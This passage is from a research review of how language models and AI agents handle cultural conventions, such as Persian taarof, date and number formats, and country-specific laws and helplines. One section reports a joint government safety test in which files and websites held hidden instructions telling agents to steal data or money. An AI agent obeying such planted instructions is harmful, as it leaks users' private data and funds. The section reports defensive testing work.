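The team collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote role-play scenarios based on them. Each scenario gives a place, a role for the user, a role for the model, some background and the user's opening line. A separate note, which the model doesn't see, describes the reply that Iranian norms call for. GPT-4 wrote two variations of each scenario, and five native speakers reviewed them all. The finished test, TaarofBench, has 450 scenarios. (The paper gives the number of originals as 100 in one place and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total.)

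About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof and the rest for a direct reply, so a model that refuses everything will fail part of the test. In one scenario, a boss pouring coffee offers an employee a cup, which the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting and offers the CEO a taste. The CEO should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

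GPT-4 also marked each reply yes or no for whether it met the expectation in the note. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

### Models and outsiders make similar mistakes

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. The team also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people who typically grew up abroad with Persian at home) and 11 non-Iranians.

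| Who replied | Correct when the situation called for taarof | Correct when it called for a direct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models' high scores in the last column don't show that they know when taarof is out of place, because someone who has never heard of taarof would also accept the tea at the meeting. The same habit of answering directly gives the wrong response when the boss offers coffee.

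All five models did best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first. They had the most trouble with compliments and with making requests.

The models did much better in situations that called for taarof when prompted in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points and Claude's by 25, while the two smaller models gained 11 to 13. The larger models could evidently handle taarof much better than their English replies suggested. Yet removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts hardly changed their results, so they seem to have made little use of the country.

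In the survey of 90 societies, using the local language helped far less. One possible reason is that taarof relies on set phrases, such as *ghabel nadare* (roughly "it's nothing"), which drivers and shopkeepers say when declining payment. A model writing in Persian may produce these phrases automatically.

Training on Persian text didn't have the same effect as prompting in Persian. Dorna scored 40.7%, slightly below Llama 3. Persian training may even have made its successor, Dorna2, worse at judging Persian customs. Sakhaeirad and colleagues gave seven open models pairs of stories in which someone either follows a custom or breaks it. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters a room, and her younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. Llama 3.1 8B approved 63% of the proper behaviours and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, the same model with added Persian training,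 approved 91% but rejected only 30%. It averaged 60.5%, compared with 68% for Llama 3.1, and a model that approved everything would score 50%. The researchers suggest that Persian texts mostly mention traditions favourably, so the model learns to approve anything that sounds traditional.

### Polite and wrong

Software that rates politeness misses most of these failures. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier, which rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite. Only 41.7% met Iranian expectations, so at least 42.8% of the replies received one of those ratings but did not meet those expectations. In one case, a co-worker offers to share their lunch, and the model thanks them and says it would love to try some. The classifier rated this reply polite, as most English speakers would, but the model should have declined first.

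A better classifier of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because its only input would still be the reply. Like the model at the red light, it would need the country as an input, and also the situation and what the other person had said.

Outsiders can also mistake Iranian politeness for rudeness. In one scenario, a guest has turned down chocolate several times, and the host says they won't take no for an answer. Iranian norms call for the guest to accept. A non-Iranian participant found the host's insistence offensive and replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

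A reply can pass the test for a bad reason. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner, and its stated reason was that the man customarily pays. Nobody had told the model it was playing a man, and an Iranian of either sex would be expected to insist. In 110 matched pairs of scenarios, GPT-4o met expectations 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man.

### Two ways to train the model

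The team then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model sees scenarios with suitable replies and learns to produce similar ones. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also shows it what to avoid. It pairs a suitable reply, y⁺, with an unsuitable one, y⁻, for the same scenario x, and minimises this quantity:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

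Here π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose training doubles the probability that the passenger insists on paying and halves the probability that they thank the driver for a free ride. The part in square brackets then rises from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39. If β is 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

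The team trained on 345 scenarios and tested on the other 105, keeping all variations of a scenario on the same side of the split. The training replies came from the five models and GPT-4. As a cheaper alternative, the team put 12 worked examples in the prompt and did no training. These are the percentages of correct replies:

| Method | New scenarios, taarof | New scenarios, direct reply | Training scenarios, taarof | Training scenarios, direct reply |
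|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 86.6 |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | – | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 98.2 |
| DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 85.7 |

During supervised fine-tuning, the model seems to have memorised much of its training material, since it scored 93.5% on scenarios it had seen and 59.0% on new ones. The fine-tuned model got only one more new scenario right than the model with 12 examples in its prompt.

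DPO did better on new scenarios than on its training scenarios, so memorising can't explain its gain. Showing the model the tempting wrong answer may have helped. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning, because that model was trained on its data ten times and the DPO model three times, and more repetition makes memorising more likely.

### Taarof or the test?

The DPO model can apply what it learned to situations it hasn't seen, so it learned more than the format of a test. Its score also rose where a direct reply was right, although only by two scenarios out of 27, so it didn't simply start refusing everything.

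This is much less than learning taarof, however. Each test conversation ends after one reply, so a model that would refuse every offer of coffee does as well as one that would accept the third. The team split the data by scenario, not by type of taarof, so the new scenarios mostly call for kinds of reply that the model had already been trained on. GPT-4 wrote the variations, supplied some of the training replies and marked the results, which may have favoured phrases that GPT-4 tends to rate highly.

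One response that the team presents as a success seems to misuse a stock phrase. When a friend offered to buy popcorn at a cinema, the DPO model insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home". The trained models also still failed when taarof meant holding back instead of refusing. When a grandfather asked about a family holiday, the DPO model proposed the Caspian Sea or Persepolis, though a grandchild should let the elders speak first.

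A more demanding test would leave one kind of taarof, such as replies to compliments, out of the training. Its conversations would run for several turns and include sincere offers. It should also include scenarios set outside Iran, because all the training scenarios were Iranian. A model that has learned to decline help in Tehran might do the same in Toronto, where the friend who offered would take the refusal literally.

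### Newer models and other languages

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers too small a part of one culture to measure cultural alignment in general. This is a fair warning against treating the score as a measure of how much a model knows about Iran. But a narrow test makes it easier to see what training on one practice has changed, and work on other languages in 2026 has used narrow tests for this reason.

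*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied polite insults in a Chinese television drama about rival consorts at the imperial court. One consort congratulates another on conceiving within days, when everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited her. The compliment implies that the child isn't his. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models tested, correctly classified 89.6% of the lines as sincere, mocking or openly rude. It scored only 58.4% when it had to describe in its own words how each listener would react.

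The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on expert interpretations of the drama. Its multiple-choice score rose from 36.8% to 67.0%, while its score for describing reactions barely changed, from 26.9% to 27.4%. The uneven gains suggest that the model partly learned the test format. Some of what it learned also carried over to six other tests of sarcasm and indirect meaning in Chinese and English, where it improved without training on them. Practice at producing answers in a fixed form may have made free description harder.

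The opposite happened in a study of customs in the 22 countries of the Arab League. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, used DPO on Jais, an Arabic-focused model, and tested it on combinations of country and topic left out of the training. For English prompts, an AI judge's rating of how well the replies suited the culture rose from 3.41 to 4.33 out of 5, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 52.6%. The judge's rating of general quality also rose by about a point, so much of the gain probably came from better writing. GPT-5.4, without this training, answered 79.2% of the English multiple-choice questions correctly.

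Japanese and Korean also have conventions that a literal reader can miss. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a task on Japanese refusals in which the wrong options are grammatical but too blunt. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) found that models began to misunderstand remarks at a lower level of indirectness in Korean than in English, although a given level may not mean the same in both languages.

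### Should a chatbot practise taarof itself?

TaarofBench always gives the model a human role, such as a guest or an employee, so it doesn't show what Iranians want from a chatbot. Playing down a compliment is harmless and may make a Persian conversation feel more natural, but refusing a request at first to show modesty would waste the user's time.

The harder case is a user who declines something. Someone who tells a chatbot not to go to any trouble may be hoping it will offer again, and one more offer does little harm. But a chatbot that treats every refusal as ritual will eventually override someone who meant it, so it should accept a refusal when money or personal data is at stake.

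There are fewer problems when a chatbot helps someone else through an exchange. A passenger who asks it to translate the driver's words needs to know that the driver called them a guest and that they should still pay.

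## AI agents that act under foreign rules and conventions

An AI agent may buy a ticket, file a form or send an email before anyone checks its work, so a wrong assumption about local rules or conventions can lead directly to a wasted payment or an invalid application. By contrast, a passenger who gets a bad translation from a chatbot can still decide whether to pay the driver.

### One booking, two possible dates

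Suppose that in February 2026 someone in Leeds tells an agent to book a hotel room in Chicago for 03/04/2026. The user means 3 April, but an American would read the date as 4 March. To book the right night, the agent has to do four things:

1. Work out which date convention the user follows.
2. Store the date in a form with only one reading, such as 2026-04-03.
3. Convert it to the website's format. The hotel's site expects the month first, so the agent has to type 04/03/2026.
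4. Read the confirmation page, which says "Friday, April 3", and compare it with the stored date before paying.

An agent that understands the user perfectly can still book the wrong date, because copying a date as typed works only when the user and the website use the same date format. If the user types 03/04 to mean 3 April and the agent copies it into an American site, the site will book 4 March.

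Testers can easily miss a swapped day and month. A site that expects the month first will reject 25/12/2026, because there is no 25th month, but it will accept 03/04/2026. In an ordinary year, 132 dates, more than a third of the total, can be swapped without triggering an error message because the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month.

The agent has several clues to the user's convention, but each can mislead:

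| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's home address is in Leeds | Day first | An American living in Leeds may still write the month first |
| The device is set to American English | Month first | Many people never change the default setting |
| The calendar shows a flight to Chicago on 3 April | 3 April | The user may also be planning a trip in March |
| The hotel is in Chicago | Nothing about the user | The agent may assume that the user writes dates as the hotel does |

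In February, an agent with conflicting clues about a date should ask whether the user means Friday 3 April or Wednesday 4 March. Including the weekday gives the user another chance to notice a mistake. After 4 March, the agent could work out the date itself, because only 3 April would still be in the future.

### A clock for a friend in China

Customs are harder to handle than date formats because websites have no field for them. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested agents on requests set in 17 countries. In one request, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock suggests seeing someone off at death, so a clock is an unlucky gift. Three native speakers from each country helped check such norms.

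The team wrote 618 requests that broke a norm and 607 that respected one, for online shops and discussion forums. In another 622 cases, the request was harmless but the web page conflicted with a norm. For example, if a user asks for a present for a friend and the page offers only loud clocks, the agent should look elsewhere or stop.

The first four columns of results show how often a model, as an ordinary chatbot and as an agent, mentioned the norm that a request broke. The last two show how often the agent used an offending product or comment from a page. All figures are percentages.

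| Model | Shop, chatbot | Shop, agent | Forum, chatbot | Forum, agent | Used offending product | Used offending comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 7.9 | 57.1 | 7.6 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4 | 22.0 | 5.4 | 46.9 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 51.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 9.3 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 15.5 |

On forums, every model mentioned the norm far more often as a chatbot than as an agent, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the agents' omissions. The agents' instructions probably contributed, because they called for actions such as clicking and searching, and for the answer "N/A" if a task was impossible. When the researchers told agents to explain any conflict with a norm and showed them two examples, GPT-4 mentioned the norm in 32.2% of shopping requests and 53.4% of forum requests, more often than it had as a chatbot. But its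 rate of helpful answers to harmless shopping requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%.

An agent can also avoid buying products that violate a norm because it can't buy anything at all. GPT-4o completed only 9.6% of ordinary shopping and forum tasks in a separate test, and the team found that some fine-tuned agents had stopped early. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. However, *CultureForest* (2026) found that leading models still often failed to apply norms they knew when answering open-ended questions.

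### Decimal commas and time zones

*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents get local formats wrong. It contains 1,600 office tasks for invented users in seven languages, with separate British and American sets. The agents worked with spreadsheets, documents, emails and calendars. To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and leave every unrelated file unchanged.

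In a French task, the agent has to check a travel claim for 112 kilometres at €0.38 each and email the result to the treasurer. The correct amount is "42,56", with a decimal comma, and the test marks "42.56" as wrong.

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 58.4% of the American tasks and 38.6% of the Chinese ones, or 49.2% overall. The gap was smaller for the Chinese-developed Qwen-3-32B, which succeeded in 56.0% of the American tasks and 43.5% of the Chinese ones. Newer models have since outperformed both.

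The team inspected 400 failed attempts. The agent had used the conventions of the wrong place in 6.8% of the failures in English and 21.4% of those in other languages. These are shares of failures, so the shares of all tasks are smaller. The team considers such errors the main reason agents did worse in languages other than English.

A rough calculation supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 42.4% of the English tasks and 53.6% of the tasks in other languages. If the shares above applied to it, wrong conventions would have caused it to fail 2.9% of the English tasks and 11.5% of the others, which accounts for 8.6 points of the 11.2-point gap. But the 400 failures came from many models, so the shares may not apply to Gemini. The tasks also weren't translations of one another, so those in some languages may have been harder.

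Some of these errors would do little harm. A French treasurer, for example, would understand "42.56 euros". But "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Italy and one and a quarter in the United States, so an agent that misread it could pay a thousandth of a bill.

Time causes similar problems. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) found that models rounded Nepal's time difference of 5 hours 45 minutes from UTC, got the date wrong across the international date line and miscounted working days. When an hour occurred twice because clocks went back, they sometimes chose the wrong occurrence. Fine-tuning helped a lot with artificial questions but much less with naturally worded ones. An agent would do better to use ordinary calendar software for these calculations, though it still has to give the software the right location.

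### Other languages and other countries' websites

Agents also do worse when only the language changes. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) translates an English agent test into ten languages, using machine translation partly checked by experts. All seven agents scored lower than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and larger models didn't have smaller gaps. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which is generous for tasks like booking a flight, where a failed first attempt may already cost money.

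The agents had more trouble coordinating tools than calculating. Similarly, *BabelArena* (2026), which covers 23 languages, found that misusing tools or losing track of the steps caused a larger share of failures in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. These tests use translations of the same tasks, so they mostly measure input shift and reveal little about whether an agent knows local rules.

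An agent may perform worse if a company translates its tool descriptions as well as its conversations. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 0.68 with English tool descriptions to 0.55 with descriptions in a mixture of five languages. Most users never see these descriptions, so a company could often leave them in English.

In *GTA* (2026), two web agents did worse on Italian, German and Japanese sites than on English ones, but the sites also differed in layout and content. *LoWAgent* (2026) is designed to separate these effects by using the same 450 tasks in five languages on six purpose-built sites, including railway and airline sites and a government portal.

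*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that the same website may change its language, hide functions or show the cookie notices that EU law requires, depending on the country it is visited from. It suggests running all agents from one country, such as the United States, to make their scores comparable. That is sensible for ranking agents, but it removes the differences that a European user's agent will meet. A company planning to sell an agent in Europe should therefore repeat the test from Europe.

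### Joint tests in nine languages

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom, among others, have tested whether AI agents behave safely in different languages. They ran the tests as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* announced the results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

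The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse. Other requests were harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Others were harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another contact, and the agent could ask for clarification.

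The larger of the two agents behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one did so in 14% to 35%, averaging 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger agent. On tasks with hidden instructions to leak private data, the larger agent did better in French (92%) than in English (84%).

These results don't establish a ranking of languages. Each agent attempted each task once, and three tasks are enough to change a language's score by two points. The pass rate also depends on both caution and skill, because an agent that couldn't use its tools failed even a harmless task. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks this way.

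Translation itself caused some failures. The institutes had to translate both the tools and the requests, and sometimes changed a name in one but not the other, so the tool couldn't find it. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English and failed, while the other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded.

A task can also be translated correctly but still be set in the wrong country. The Hindi translators replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money, and some international bank account numbers with UPI, India's payment system. But the institutes didn't adapt every task this way, so the results reflect differences in language more than differences in local conventions.

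Automated grading was another problem. Two language models graded the agents, and people then checked the same attempts. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the models' grades differed from people's on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than people.

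Automated graders made large errors in English too. On 25 English tasks with hidden instructions to leak private data, people passed 84% of one agent's attempts, while an automated grader passed 28%. That difference is more than twice the gap between the larger agent's best and worst languages. A comparison of languages that relied on this grader could easily measure the grader's weaknesses instead of the agent's.

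### Advice for the wrong country

An agent that speaks the user's language well may still apply the wrong law. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as chatbots on 2,342 questions about laws and customs in 50 countries. Some rules also vary within a country. The team notes, for example, that West Bengal allows the slaughter of cows, although India generally prohibits it.

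Each question calls for one of four kinds of answer. If someone is about to break a local rule, the model should warn them. If the question doesn't name a country, the model should mention places where the behaviour would be a problem. It should decline to rank cultures or impose one group's rules on another, and it should answer harmless questions without a warning. A model that picked among these at random would be right 25% of the time.

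| Model | Relevant rules it mentioned | Rules it mentioned that were relevant | Right kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 16.2% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with retrieved rules | 40.7% | 16.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with the correct rules | 50.7% | 34.7% | 33.2% |
| Small model trained for the task | 52.1% | 14.9% | 47.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo generated the rules, which the team then checked, so it should have been able to recall most of them. Even with the correct rules in its prompt, it mentioned only about half. The small model was trained on when to warn and when simply to answer, but its score probably benefited from training questions produced by the same process as the test. GPT-4o mentioned 40% of the relevant rules for Western countries and 31% for others. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

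People often forget to say which country they mean. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts, in English and Chinese, about matters such as unemployment insurance. None of the prompts named a country. The models gave 2,520 answers under three sets of instructions.

With no added instructions, the models often compared countries or answered in general terms, and American-developed models applied American rules to 29% of the English prompts. When instructed to give a single answer, the seven models together applied American rules to 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Models developed in China applied American rules to English prompts more often (81%) than American models did (70%). The language of the prompt therefore seems to affect which country's rules a model applies more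 than the developer's location does.

An agent filling in a form usually has to give a single answer, because it can't submit a comparison of three tax systems. Wang and Suresh didn't test agents, but their 74.5% figure is probably a better guide than the 29% to what an agent would do if it didn't ask for clarification. Real requests may contain more clues about the country, such as a currency or the name of an agency, but Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about accountants correcting AI advice that had applied American tax rules to Canadians.

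A chatbot's mistake about which country a user is in can matter most in an emergency. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested how 29 chatbots responded to messages suggesting a risk of suicide. According to Scienceline, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those initially gave phone numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the numbers were American. Even after the researchers gave a location, only just over half of the chatbots provided the right emergency number.

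An AI assistant needs the right crisis helpline number as well as the user's location. OpenAI says ChatGPT chooses helplines by the user's location, with help from a partner called ThroughLine. A maintained directory should be more reliable than a model's memory, because phone numbers change. In a crisis, an assistant should immediately give the number for the most likely country and name that country, instead of making the person answer a question first.

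### Inferring, asking and looking things up

Each remedy has its own costs:

| Remedy | Privacy | Friction | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the user's location | Worse the more precise the location is | Very little | Treats everyone in a place alike |
| Asking | Users choose what to share | The most for users | The least |
| Retrieving local rules | Searches may reveal a private problem | Slower answers and sometimes irrelevant warnings | Low for laws, higher for customs |
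| Employing local evaluators | Low if the test users are invented | None for users, but expensive for the developer | Depends on whom the developer employs |

A device's location shows where the user is, but another place's law may apply. A Canadian on holiday in Florida still has to follow Canadian tax rules. The location also has to be precise enough for the question. *Place Matters* (2025) names the city in its legal questions because some rules are local. Knowing the country is enough to choose most helplines, so an assistant has no reason to collect a street address for that.

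An AI assistant can avoid guessing which location's rules apply by asking the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. In a bad answer, the assistant says that tenants generally have 30 days to file a claim. In a good one, it offers to explain the usual steps, but asks for the tenant's location and the date they told the landlord about the problem before stating a deadline. Yao, Zhang and Huang (*Intelligent Legal Assistant*, 2025) built a system that has users select their location before it answers a legal question.

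Frequent questions are annoying, and Wang and Suresh warn that they can be a particular burden for newcomers who don't know the official terms. An agent working overnight may also lose hours waiting for a reply. It makes sense to ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the interruption:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the agent booking the Chicago hotel is 95% sure that the user means 3 April, and the room costs $300 with no refund. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.05 × $300 = $15, and most people would rather answer a short question than take that risk. If cancelling were free, the agent could reasonably book the room and show the user the full date.

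If 1,000 people make similar bookings, an agent that guesses correctly 95% of the time will get about 50 of them wrong. Those 50 will mostly be people who don't fit the clues, such as Americans living in Leeds, and the agent may get their dates wrong every time. An agent that guesses which law applies from a user's language may likewise be wrong every time for a Chinese speaker in Canada.

A system that has to guess can at least state its assumption. When a question names no country, *WildSEEK* (2026) marks down an answer that assumes American law without saying so, but accepts one that clearly says its information is American. A booking agent can state its assumption by showing the date as "Friday 3 April" before it pays.

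Once an agent knows which place's rules apply, it can look them up, as a driving system can with a traffic handbook, but it may have to search in another language. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested ten agent systems on questions whose evidence was spread across languages. The agents often failed to search in all the languages they needed or to connect what they found. An agent that looks up Polish tenancy law only in English may find a relocation company's summary and miss a recent change to the law. An agent may also rely on a travel site that describes a custom incorrectly, as the CultureLens results suggested.

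An agent should treat the laws and customs it retrieves differently. If the law forbids a purchase, the agent shouldn't make it. If the user wants to buy a clock for a Chinese friend, the agent can mention the custom against giving clocks as gifts and then let the user decide, because the friend may collect them.

Local evaluators can find mistakes before an agent reaches its users. Ranaldi and colleagues paid people £12 an hour to check whether the *WorldBench* tasks were realistic for the country where they were born and lived. Each of the eight sets had 40 evaluators. Each new country adds to the expense of this checking. It also risks stereotyping, since one person may mistake their own family's habits for a national custom. Only a quarter of the tasks had a second evaluator. Giving every task at least two, from different regions or generations, would show where local people disagree.
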